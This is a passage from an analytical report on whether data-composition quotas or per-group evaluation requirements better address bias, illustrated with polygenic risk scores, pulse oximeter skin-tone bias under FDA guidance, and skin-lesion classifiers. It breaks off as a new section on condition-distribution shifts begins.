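Most participants in these studies have been of European ancestry, and the scores are much less accurate for everyone else. Krieger (2026), in *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations*, cites a comparison in which accuracy was lower by a factor of 1.6 in Hispanic or Latino people, 1.7 in South Asians, 2.5 in East Asians and 4.9 in Africans, a loss of about 80% for the last group. Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, also give a loss of about 80%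 for African-ancestry groups, based on two studies, one of 17 traits and one of 245. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that European-based scores for smoking, drinking and similar traits kept only 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry.

Part of the loss arises because a score often relies on markers, which may have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. This link varies in strength between populations and tends to extend over shorter distances in African ones. The variation a marker can explain is proportional to the square of its correlation with the causal variant. If the correlation is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in Africans, the marker captures 81% of the causal variant's contribution in Europeans and 16% in Africans. That alone is a loss of 80%, even though the causal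 variant has the same effect in both groups.

A variant's contribution also depends on its frequency, f, because the variation it accounts for is proportional to 2f(1 − f). A variant with a frequency of 30% in Europe and 2% in another population therefore contributes about a tenth as much in the second. A score built from European data can't include variants found only in Africa. Diet, health care and the way doctors record a condition also differ between places, and counting variants won't correct for these differences.

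### What the new multi-ancestry datasets have recovered

The largest recent attempt is a score for body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. In *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course*, Smit and colleagues (2025) built the score from studies of up to 5.1 million people, 71.1% of them of European ancestry and 4.6% of African ancestry. It explained 17.6% of the variation in BMI among Europeans in the UK Biobank and 16% among East Asian Americans, but 6.3% and 5.1% in two groups of African Americans and 2.2% in rural Uganda.

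An older, widely used score, based on about 339,000 mostly European people, had explained about 8.5% of the variation in adults. The new score explained 1.9 to 2.6 times as much across the test groups. Europeans gained at about the same rate as the others, so the relative gap hardly closed and the absolute gap grew. The African Americans now at 6.3% must have been at roughly 2.4% to 3.3% with the old score, which put them 5 to 6 points behind Europeans, compared with 11 points now.

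The number of people from each group explains little of the remaining gap. The data included up to 75,000 people of South Asian ancestry and up to 239,000 of African ancestry. Yet in the UK Biobank samples that the team used to tune the score, it explained 15.3% of the variation among Central and South Asians and only 7.2% among people of African ancestry. Oselu and colleagues report that accuracy falls as genetic distance from the training population grows, so South Asians, who are genetically closer to Europeans, probably benefit more from the European data.

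Data from other groups still helped people of African ancestry. The combined score explained 2.6 times as much of their variation as the best score built from African-ancestry data alone. The scaling law's second term describes this effect.

More African data would help too, but linking a variant to a trait takes far more people than finding a single harmless variant. G278E, for example, would probably have shown up among 100 people. Researchers normally accept a link between a variant and a trait only if the odds of a chance result are below 1 in 20 million. A variant that explains 0.01% of the variation in BMI has an even chance of passing that test in a study of about 300,000 people whose BMI has been measured.

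A second BMI score shows a similar pattern. *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score into a machine learning weight gain prediction model* (2026) reports that the score explained 9.88% of the variation in BMI among people of European ancestry, 2.6% among people of African ancestry, and between 6% and 8% in the other groups.

Results are better for coronary artery disease, which Krieger considers the most advanced example. A score that combined data from five ancestries improved prediction across diverse groups, though gaps between the groups persisted. For type 2 diabetes, multi-ancestry scores also predict better than older ones, but their accuracy varies with age, sex, obesity and blood pressure. Krieger concludes that adding samples is not enough for people of mixed ancestry and the models also need to account for which stretches of DNA came from which ancestors.

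A rule that asked for data from people of "African ancestry" could leave much of this problem unsolved. Most people in Smit and colleagues' training data were African American, which may be one reason the score did so badly in rural Uganda, where diets and average weight are also very different. Oselu and colleagues warn that a score's accuracy can differ sharply even between neighbouring populations within Africa.

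## Pulse oximeters: a composition rule in practice since 2013

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Since 2013 the FDA has recommended that companies include people with dark skin when they test these devices. Unlike Article 10 of the EU AI Act, this recommendation has been in place long enough for researchers to study the results. Many oximeters still read too high on darker skin, and hospitals still miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white ones.

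### How an oximeter turns light into a number

The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red and more of the infrared than blood that doesn't. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the light that reaches the sensor pulses slightly. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then it divides the red result by the infrared one:

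R = (pulse_red / steady_red) / (pulse_infrared / steady_infrared)

Light scatters in skin and bone, so theory alone can't convert R into an accurate oxygen level. Manufacturers rely on volunteers instead. Healthy adults breathe air with less and less oxygen while technicians record R and draw blood from an artery. A laboratory instrument measures the true *arterial saturation*, SaO2, which is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. The manufacturer fits a curve through these pairs of numbers and stores it in the device, which uses it to turn R into an estimate, SpO2. A common textbook approximation is

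SpO2 ≈ 110 − 25 · R

An R of 0.5 gives a reading of 97.5%, and an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

The curve is a very small trained model whose only input is R. The volunteers used to fit it are its training set. A second group of volunteers, on whom the manufacturer checks the finished device, is the test set.

Skin pigment seems to affect pulse oximeter readings, although in theory it shouldn't. Melanin absorbs light but doesn't pulse, so if it halves the red light, it should halve both the pulsing and the steady parts of the signal and leave R unchanged. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* suggests that melanin's stronger absorption of red light may push readings up. It adds that researchers still need to measure this effect and find out how much poor circulation and cheap components add to it.

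Suppose that, at the same R, true saturation is 1.5 points lower in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. A curve fitted only to light-skinned volunteers will be accurate for light-skinned people and read 1.5 points too high for dark-skinned people. If the manufacturer recruits equal numbers of each, the curve will read 0.75 points too low for light-skinned people and 0.75 points too high for dark-skinned people. The gap is still 1.5 points, because R is the curve's only input and both groups get the same reading at the same R. More diverse calibration data would spread the error across both groups, but to remove it the manufacturer would have to change the device, for example by adding a sensor that measures skin tone.

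### Measuring the error

The standard measure of an oximeter's accuracy is *A_RMS*, short for accuracy root mean square. Over n pairs of readings,

A_RMS = √( Σ (SpO2 − SaO2)² / n )

According to the FDA, recently cleared oximeters typically have an A_RMS of 2 to 3%. For an oximeter at 3%, about two-thirds of the test readings were within 3 percentage points of the blood measurement, and about 95% were within 6.

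A_RMS combines two kinds of error. *Bias* is the average error, and *precision* is the spread of the errors around that average:

A_RMS² = bias² + precision²

Squaring the bias removes its sign, so a device that reads 0.75 points too high scores the same as one that reads 0.75 too low. But a reading that is too low may lead to oxygen the patient doesn't need, while one that is too high can hide a dangerous drop in saturation. Doctors call it *occult hypoxaemia* when arterial saturation is very low, typically below 88%, but the oximeter shows an acceptable number, such as 93%. Studies use slightly different cut-offs.

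The compromise curve above shows how much this can matter. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the device's precision is 2 points, and staff act only on readings of 94% or lower. The results below assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

| | Bias | A_RMS | Chance of a reading above 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | −0.75 | 2.1% | 3% |
| Dark skin | +0.75 | 2.1% | 13% |

The A_RMS is the same in both groups, but staff would miss the problem about four times as often in patients with dark skin.

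### Measuring skin tone

A rule about skin tone also needs a way to measure it. The *Fitzpatrick scale* sorts people into six types, I to VI, by how easily their skin burns and tans. It relies on questions about sun exposure, but oximeter researchers often choose a type by looking at a volunteer's face. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) compared such visual judgements with instrument readings in 34 healthy volunteers. The visual judgements often put people in a dark category when the instrument did not.

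The *Monk Skin Tone scale* is also visual but has ten shades. According to MedTech Dive, it is intended to be more representative than the Fitzpatrick scale.

The *individual typology angle*, or ITA, comes from an instrument that measures the colour of light reflected by the skin. If L* is the skin's lightness and b* its yellowness, then

ITA = arctan( (L* − 50) / b* ) × 180/π

Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. With L* = 35 and the same b*, the ITA is −45°, which counts as dark because it is below the usual boundary of −30°. ITA varies across the body, so a forehead reading may not apply to the fingertip.

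### The 2013 recommendation

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended testing each oximeter on at least ten healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% of the group if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". Leeb and colleagues point out that the agency never defined the term. The recommendations were nonbinding, so a company could choose another approach.

The quota covered only the test volunteers. A company could fit its curve only to data from people with light skin, add two people with dark skin to the test and still meet the recommendation. The pass mark was an A_RMS of no more than 3% for all volunteers pooled, with no separate mark for those with darker skin.

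Pooling results across skin tones can hide a large error in one group. For example, a device with a precision of 2 points could be unbiased on light skin but read 3 points too high on dark skin.

| Share of readings from people with dark skin | Pooled A_RMS | Result at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | Pass |
| 20% | 2.4% | Pass |
| 50% | 2.9% | Pass |
| 100% | 3.6% | Fail |

The device passes with the recommended two people out of ten, and it would still pass if the FDA had asked for five.

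Leeb and colleagues found something similar in a real product, the FDA-cleared Masimo MightySat. Its overall A_RMS was 2.1%. When true saturation was between 70% and 80%, its A_RMS was 1.7% in the group with the lightest skin and 4.3% in the group with the darkest, for whom it read 4 points too high on average. The figures for the darkest group come from only 16 readings, so they are imprecise, but a pooled score would not have shown the problem. Of the 11 devices in the study, five had an A_RMS above 3%, and nine did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

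Few companies seem to have followed even this modest recommendation. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's public clearance summaries from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. At least one term appeared in 4.1% of summaries before the guidance and in 25% since 2016. A company may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, and a summary can mention skin colour without giving results, so these figures are a better measure of disclosure than of testing. Still, three-quarters of the summaries since 2016 contained none of the terms, so a doctor could not have learned from them how the oximeter performs on dark skin.

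### Harm to patients

The problem drew wide attention in December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with blood samples taken at about the same time. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

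Later studies found the same pattern but a smaller gap. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, combined 15 studies with more than 200,000 hospital patients. Occult hypoxaemia was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in white patients when counted by patient, and 2.31 times when counted by measurement. It was 1.39 times as common in patients from other minority groups, whom the team had to combine. The studies relied on self-reported race, which is a poor guide to skin tone, and many didn't record which oximeter the hospital used. (The team quotes Sjoding's figures as 11.4% and 3.4%.)

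An overestimate matters most when treatment depends on an oxygen threshold, as it did for some COVID-19 drugs. Parr and colleagues describe a study of 1,903 COVID-19 patients in one US health system. Among patients whose oxygen had probably fallen before the oximeter showed it, the rate at which doctors recognised that patients qualified for treatment was 29% lower for Black patients and 23% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients.

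A larger study included 8,635 COVID-19 patients at 186 US facilities. Black patients had 46% higher odds than white patients of having a need for treatment that the oximeter missed. Patients with a missed need, whatever their race, were somewhat less likely to get the treatment and had more than twice the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but they were no more likely to die in hospital.

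Two other studies did find higher death rates among patients with occult hypoxaemia. But sicker patients tend to have worse circulation, which makes oximeters less reliable, and are also more likely to die, so the false readings may not have caused the deaths. Parr and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to say how much clinical outcomes differ by race. The evidence of harm is strong for missed hypoxaemia, reasonable for delayed treatment and weak for deaths.

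### Five oximeters on 903 patients

In 2021 and 2022, the best evidence came from hospital records that listed patients' race but often not the oximeter used. England's National Health Service (NHS), which had sent cheap fingertip oximeters to COVID-19 patients at home, asked for better evidence. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of those oximeter models on 903 ventilated adults in 24 English intensive care units.

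Each patient wore up to two of the oximeters on the same hand. Staff recorded the readings just before drawing arterial blood for the patient's routine tests, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. They measured skin tone on the back of the hand with an instrument. The team deliberately oversampled people with darker skin, and about half the patients were in the "brown" or "dark" categories.

All five devices gave higher readings on darker skin. At the same true saturation, the average reading for a patient with typical dark skin (an ITA of −44°) was 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than for one with typical light skin (46°), depending on the device.

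These small differences had large effects on diagnosis. The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues therefore counted how often each device showed more than 94% when true saturation was 92% or less. Across the devices, this false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the device, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin.

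False alarms, however, were less common on darker skin. All the devices tended to read too low when saturation was high and too high when it was low, so the extra points on darker skin made readings more accurate at high saturations and less accurate at low ones. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Much of the difference resembles a change in an alarm threshold, although the devices also tended to rank patients by oxygen level less accurately on darker skin.

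A_RMS showed no clear pattern by skin tone, even though the team estimated it across the whole range of skin tones instead of pooling everyone. It depended mostly on the spread of the errors, so a difference in bias of about one percentage point barely changed it. A regulator could therefore require an A_RMS below 3% for every skin tone and still miss the problem. To detect it, the regulator would need to check the signed bias or the false negative rate.

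The study tested these oximeters in intensive care, but the NHS supplied them for use at home. Intensive care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which other research has found makes the skin-tone bias worse, so the gap may be smaller at home. Only 16% of the blood measurements were at or below 92%, and too few were below 88% to measure occult hypoxaemia precisely. The results also don't apply directly to the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

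### The FDA's 2025 draft

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much stronger recommendation. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) keeps the quota but makes it larger and more precise:

- The test should include at least 150 healthy adults and at least 3,000 pairs of readings.
- At least a quarter of the volunteers should fall into each of three bands of the Monk scale: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10.
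- At least half of those in the darkest band should have an ITA of −50° or lower on the forehead, which stops a company from filling the band with people near its lighter edge.

The draft also limits differences between groups, whereas the agency's draft on AI devices calls for results by subgroup but sets no general limit. The largest difference in bias between any two bands must be less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points between 70% and 85%. The same limits apply to the change in bias across a 100° change in ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin. Overall A_RMS must still be below 3%.

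Companies should show with statistical confidence that they meet all these limits, which makes the limits stricter than they look. The next table assumes that each volunteer's average error differs from the group's average by about 1.5 points. It gives the approximate margin of error on the difference between two groups, and the largest measured difference that would still let a company show that the true difference is below 1.5 points.

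| Volunteers in the test | Groups compared | 95% margin of error | Largest measured difference that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 8 | ±2.3 points | None |
| 24 | 8 and 8 | ±1.5 points | About 0 |
| 150 | 50 and 50 | ±0.6 points | About 0.9 |

No device, however good, could have passed such a test with ten people, as in 2013. Parr and colleagues quote the FDA as acknowledging that the earlier studies were too small to detect differences between demographic groups.

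Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called the figure of 150 people arbitrary and preferred the 24 in a draft of the international standard, according to *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025). They also warned that too few laboratories can run such large studies, which could cause shortages, including of oximeters for newborns. AdvaMed added that makers of home oximeters might avoid FDA review by selling them as "wellness" products. The arithmetic above supports the FDA on sample size if it keeps the 1.5-point limit, although the right number depends on how much people vary. The warning about wellness products is a stronger objection, because a stricter rule doesn't help people who buy devices it doesn't cover.

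Critics have also argued that the draft is too weak. Martin and colleagues note that 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they measured, and those differences came with much higher false negative rates on dark skin. In the compromise curve example, a 1.5-point gap raised the rate from 3% to 13%. The American Medical Association objected that under the draft, labels would show whether a company had tested its device on diverse skin tones, but the company wouldn't have to disclose where the device performs badly.

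Another weakness is that the volunteers are healthy, and laboratories may warm their hands to improve circulation, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*. Hospital patients are often cold, in shock or on drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In the recent hospital data that Parr and colleagues pooled, the spread of errors was about 4 points, compared with about 1.6 in older studies. For poor circulation, the FDA suggests checking accuracy on a machine that simulates a weak pulse, although it warns in the same document that such machines are "not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy". Volunteers with a perfect mix of skin tones would still differ from patients in circulation, and poor circulation appears to widen the gap between skin tones.

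None of this applies to companies yet. In October 2026 the document was still a draft, on the second-tier list of guidance that, as Taylor explains, the FDA will publish if resources permit. The 2013 recommendation remains current until the new version is published, and the new version won't be binding either.

The international standard has changed faster. The 2017 edition required readings from only ten people and didn't mention skin tone, according to Martin and colleagues. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists that edition as withdrawn in April 2026 and replaced by a new one. The contents list of the new edition, ISO (2026), includes an annex on "pigmentation differential bias", the difference in bias between skin tones. DIN gives the annex's full title, which also covers sample size and study design, and marks the annex as informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements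 of its own.

### Thirty-four devices under old and new rules

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), which compared 34 oximeters in healthy adults, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The researchers tested each device on at least 24 people, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin, and applied four sets of criteria. Two were in force at the time, and two were the versions they expected from the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

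| Criteria | Devices that passed |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017: A_RMS up to 4% | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013: A_RMS up to 3% | 22 of 34 |
| ISO, expected: A_RMS and difference in bias | 21 of 34 |
| FDA, expected: A_RMS and difference in bias | 1 of 34 |

The expected ISO and FDA criteria both limited the difference between skin tones, but 21 of the 34 oximeters passed the ISO criteria and only one passed the FDA criteria. Small test groups are probably part of the reason. With 24 people, a company can hardly prove that the difference is below 1.5 points, even if it measures no difference, and more devices passed in larger groups. The result therefore doesn't mean that the other 33 oximeters are unfair.

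The researchers also simulated drawing different volunteers and found that 18 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. A company with a borderline product could run a second small test and hope to pass with different volunteers. In its draft, the FDA makes this harder by asking companies to enrol suitable volunteers in the order they become available, and with a group of 150 the result depends much less on chance.

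Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the full range of saturations. That is a smaller share than in the English study, where all five did, or in Leeb and colleagues' study, where nine of 11 did worse on the darkest skin. The three studies used different devices and performance measures, and the English patients were critically ill. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of one device, with over 10,000 data points, and the only significant difference in bias between dark and light skin was 0.28 points. Some companies have therefore already made the gap small, even though their devices shine red light through pigmented skin. This suggests that regulators could demand the same from the rest.

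### Was the quota too small, or was it the wrong kind of rule?

One explanation for the failure is that the quota was never properly tested. Two people can't represent the range of dark skin, and the FDA had reason to ask for more, because researchers had reported since the late 1980s that oximeters read differently on dark skin. The FDA also didn't define "darkly pigmented", and most clearance summaries don't mention skin colour. Because the agency never enforced the quota, the experience since 2013 can't refute it. Defenders of composition rules can say that an adequate, mandatory quota would have exposed the problem years earlier.

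The other explanation is that the FDA required tests to include people with dark skin but didn't check their results separately. The hypothetical device with a 3-point bias on dark skin passes a pooled test even when half the readings come from people with dark skin. The English study had such a mix, with over 900 real patients, and A_RMS still didn't reveal the differences in diagnosis. On this view, stricter enforcement of the 2013 quota would have made the tests more diverse but still let through many of the same devices.

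The second explanation fits the evidence better, at least for the test data. But a pass mark for each group doesn't work without a quota. A regulator can't limit the difference in bias between skin tones if the test includes only two people with dark skin, and the simulations show that the result is unreliable even with 24. The quota in the 2025 draft supports the evaluation requirement by making the measurement precise enough to use.

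Neither explanation shows whether a quota for the calibration volunteers would have helped. The FDA didn't recommend one in 2013, and none of these studies refitted a device's curve to a different mix of people. For a device that had used only light-skinned volunteers, adding others would probably have reduced the overestimate on dark skin but made readings slightly too low on light skin. That might be worthwhile, since a missed case of hypoxaemia is usually worse than a false alarm. But a company can get the same effect by lowering every reading a little, without recruiting anyone. To narrow the gap between skin tones, it would need better hardware or more inputs. Parr and colleagues mention one experimental oximeter that uses green light and adjusts to each patient's skin tone. Its readings had a correlation of 0.76 with blood measurements, compared with 0.47 for a standard oximeter.

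Hospitals don't have to wait for new hardware if they can see which existing devices work. In the English study, the best oximeter missed 7.6% of low readings in patients with dark skin, and the worst missed 26.9% in patients with light skin, so the choice of device could matter more than the patient's skin tone. Buyers rarely get such figures. In July 2026 Philips announced FDA clearance for a new fingertip sensor. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the sensor's accuracy as an A_RMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That is a low error, but a hospital would also need the bias for each skin tone to know whether the sensor misses more low readings in patients with darker skin.

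## Skin-disease classifiers: is the missing factor skin tone or disease?

Skin-disease classifiers take a photograph of the skin and name a disease or estimate the chance of cancer. Developers have trained most of them on images of light-skinned people, and many do worse on dark skin. The standard explanation is that the training data had too few dark-skinned examples, which a quota by skin tone could address. Another possible cause is that dark-skinned patients in a new clinic have diseases that the training data lacked, and a quota by skin tone would do little about that.

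### Three classifiers on light and dark skin

The best-known evidence for the standard account is in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022). The team collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, whereas many other collections rely on dermatologists' opinions of the photographs. On the Fitzpatrick scale, 208 images showed light skin (types I and II), 241 medium skin and 207 dark skin (types V and VI). For each lesion on dark skin, the team looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. Failing that, they accepted a similar diagnosis, so that both groups had almost the same ratio of cancers to benign lesions.

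The team tested how well three classifiers distinguish cancers from benign lesions. ModelDerm is an online tool trained on images of white and Asian patients. The team built the other two using images mostly of white patients. DeepDerm follows the design of a well-known 2017 system, and the team trained the third model on HAM10000, a public image collection.

| Classifier | AUC on original test data | AUC on light skin at Stanford | AUC on dark skin at Stanford |
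|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three classifiers did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. But each classifier's AUC fell more between its original test data and Stanford's light-skinned patients than between Stanford's light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, and skin tone can't explain that larger drop. Harder cases are probably part of the reason, since a doctor had found every Stanford lesion suspicious enough to biopsy.

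The gap in missed cancers was wider. ModelDerm flagged 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm flagged 69% and 23%. Both raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. ModelDerm, for example, wrongly flagged 25% of benign lesions on light skin and 11% on dark skin. Part of the gap therefore resembles a change in the alarm threshold, as with the oximeters. The HAM10000 model had the best AUC at Stanford but flagged only 6% of all cancers, because the threshold from its original test data didn't suit the new images.

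A later review, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025), found a smaller gap. It pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone, and the AUC was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. The review found a similar drop between settings, from 0.90 in specialist clinics to 0.81 for smartphone images. The pooled figures don't separate skin tone from disease, so some of the 0.07 gap between skin types could come from differences in which diseases the patients had.

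### What fine-tuning on diverse images showed

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on 60% of the Stanford images and tested them on another 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. The gap between light and dark skin disappeared. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Each training run used only about 390 images, about 124 of which showed dark skin.

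This is strong evidence that a modest amount of the right data can help, but it doesn't show which feature of the data helped. Besides dark skin, the new images added uncommon diseases, Stanford's cameras and diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. DeepDerm had already trained on plenty of light skin, yet its AUC on light skin rose by 0.11, so something besides skin tone must have helped. Researchers could separate the causes by fine-tuning one copy of a model on only the Stanford images of light skin and another on an equally large set with mixed skin tones.

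The team also tried group DRO and two other robust training methods on DeepDerm's original data, and none narrowed the gap. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, attributed this to the lack of diverse data rather than to the methods. However, the original data had no skin-tone labels, so the team grouped the images by source and by whether the lesion was cancerous. The methods were therefore not set up to protect dark-skinned patients as a group.

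Three dermatologists also judged the Stanford photographs without the biopsy results, and their majority vote caught 84% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. Developers often use such judgements as training labels, so a company could meet a skin-tone quota with mislabelled images that train its model to miss cancers on dark skin.

### The two groups had different cancers

The matching by diagnosis worked less well for cancers than the design suggests. Common types, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 on dark skin were uncommon types, a category that included cancers that had spread to the skin from elsewhere and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that can look like a rash.

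When Daneshjou and colleagues looked only at common diseases, benign and malignant, the gap in AUC between light and dark skin disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark) and for the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81). DeepDerm still did worse on dark skin (0.64 and 0.55), as did the HAM10000 model (0.75 and 0.62). All these comparisons are imprecise because there were only 16 common cancers on dark skin.

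The formula that splits a rise in error into a mix change and a within-group change also applies here, with common and uncommon cancers as the groups. The published sensitivities imply how many of each a classifier missed. On light skin, for example, ModelDerm missed 23 of 42 common cancers and 6 of 7 uncommon ones. On dark skin, it missed 12 of 16 common cancers and 30 of 32 uncommon ones.

| | Missed on light skin | Missed on dark skin | Gap | From more uncommon cancers | From more misses within each kind |
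|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 59% | 88% | 28 points | 16 | 12 |
| DeepDerm | 31% | 77% | 46 points | 7 | 39 |
| Dermatologists | 16% | 60% | 44 points | 34 | 10 |

Disease mix accounts for most of the dermatologists' gap and over half of ModelDerm's, but for little of DeepDerm's. These estimates are rough because the light-skinned group had only seven uncommon cancers. If we use the miss rates on dark skin instead, the contribution of disease mix falls to 10 points for ModelDerm and 18 for the dermatologists, and stays at 7 for DeepDerm.

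The same 656 images therefore give some support to both accounts. DeepDerm's result fits the standard account, because it missed far more cancers of both kinds on dark skin. ModelDerm had trained on a somewhat wider range of skin tones, and a larger part of its gap came from the diseases.

### HAM10000: a training set that resembled its source

HAM10000 shows how much a "representative" dataset can leave out. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 images from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Doctors took them through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light. Earlier collections consisted mostly of moles and melanomas, and the creators wanted to correct this imbalance. They thought it helped explain why classifiers did well in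 experiments but only moderately in clinics.

They sorted the images into seven classes that cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at the two sites, and called the collection representative of the important diagnoses among such lesions. That claim is reasonable for pigmented lesions, but the collection excludes lesions without pigment and those under the nails, and none of its classes covers rashes or infections. Two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles.

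HAM10000 also has no record of skin tone. *An insight into racial bias in dermoscopy repositories* (Morales-Forero, Jaime and colleagues, 2024) audited the collection, and the team's later work cites that audit for an estimate of about 20 light-skinned patients to each dark-skinned one. According to Dermatology Times' *visual racism and racial bias persist in dermoscopy imaging*, the auditors also found that the collection lacked conditions that matter for Black patients, such as dermatosis papulosa nigra, a benign growth. HAM10000 is therefore short of both dark-skinned patients and certain diseases.

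Morales-Forero and colleagues (2025) compare the 20-to-1 ratio with a 22-to-1 ratio in the source population and conclude that dark skin was proportionally represented. The 22 seems to come from melanoma rates, which they give as 22 per 100,000 in lighter-skinned people and 0.9 in darker-skinned people. The dataset may therefore match how often each group gets melanoma, but this doesn't show that it matches the two clinics' patients.

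### The Colombian test

To see whether proportional data were enough, Morales-Forero and colleagues trained five standard image networks on HAM10000 and tested them on dermatoscope images from Bogotá. They collected 167 images and analysed 165, 107 of skin types I to III and 58 of types IV to VI.

The largest gap was in precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The ResNet-50 network had a precision of 90% on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin. The other four networks had similar gaps, and Morales-Forero and colleagues treat these gaps as the main evidence of racial bias.

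Most of that gap probably comes from prevalence, as with the enlarged hearts in the Korean study. The published figures imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin (74%) were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin (33%). If 74% of the lesions on darker skin had also been malignant, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, ResNet-50's precision there would have been about 84%, leaving a gap of 5 points instead of 41.

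The gaps in sensitivity, specificity and AUC are smaller. ResNet-50 detected 89% of cancers on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin, with an AUC of 0.88 on lighter skin and 0.78 on darker skin. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the other four networks had no significant differences in AUC. One of those four detected a slightly higher share of cancers on darker skin than on lighter skin. The results are consistent with a real disadvantage for darker skin, but the test was too small to establish one.

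### Judging representativeness by predictions

The proposal that Morales-Forero and colleagues draw from this, *predictive representativity*, doesn't depend on the Colombian result. They would compare the model's performance in a group with its performance in everyone:

PR(group) = M(group) − M(everyone)

Here M is a measure such as sensitivity. Experts choose a tolerance ε for each measure in advance, and the model represents the group if PR lies between −ε and ε. ResNet-50 caught 78.9% of cancers on darker skin and 86.7% overall, so its PR for sensitivity was −0.078. The model would pass with a tolerance of 0.10 but not 0.05.

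The same team adds an *external transportability criterion*, which requires PR to stay within the tolerance in the new population where a hospital wants to use the model as well. A model that passed in Vienna would have to pass again in Bogotá before being used there. The team intends PR for audits after training, and warns that training a model to minimise it may fit the model to quirks of the test groups.

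Comparing a group with everyone can hide a gap, because the group's own results count toward the overall figure. Only about a fifth of the cancers in the Colombian test were on darker skin. If four-fifths had been, and each group's sensitivity had stayed the same, PR for darker skin would have been −0.02. The model would then have passed even with a tolerance of 0.05, while still missing the same share of cancers on darker skin. A direct comparison between groups, like the one in the FDA's draft for oximeters, avoids this problem.

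Despite its name, predictive representativity is an evaluation requirement. It would reveal a failure on dark skin whatever the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the developer needs images of more dark-skinned patients or of more diseases. Morales-Forero and colleagues recommend oversampling real examples of darker skin, but they doubt that adding the Bogotá images to HAM10000 would make a model reliable in Colombia.

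### When the diseases change between clinics

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) gives the main rival account. Google funded the work, and its staff took part in the design and analysis. The team tested a model, trained on 41,290 cases, that ranks 419 possible skin conditions using up to six photographs and some medical history. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three.

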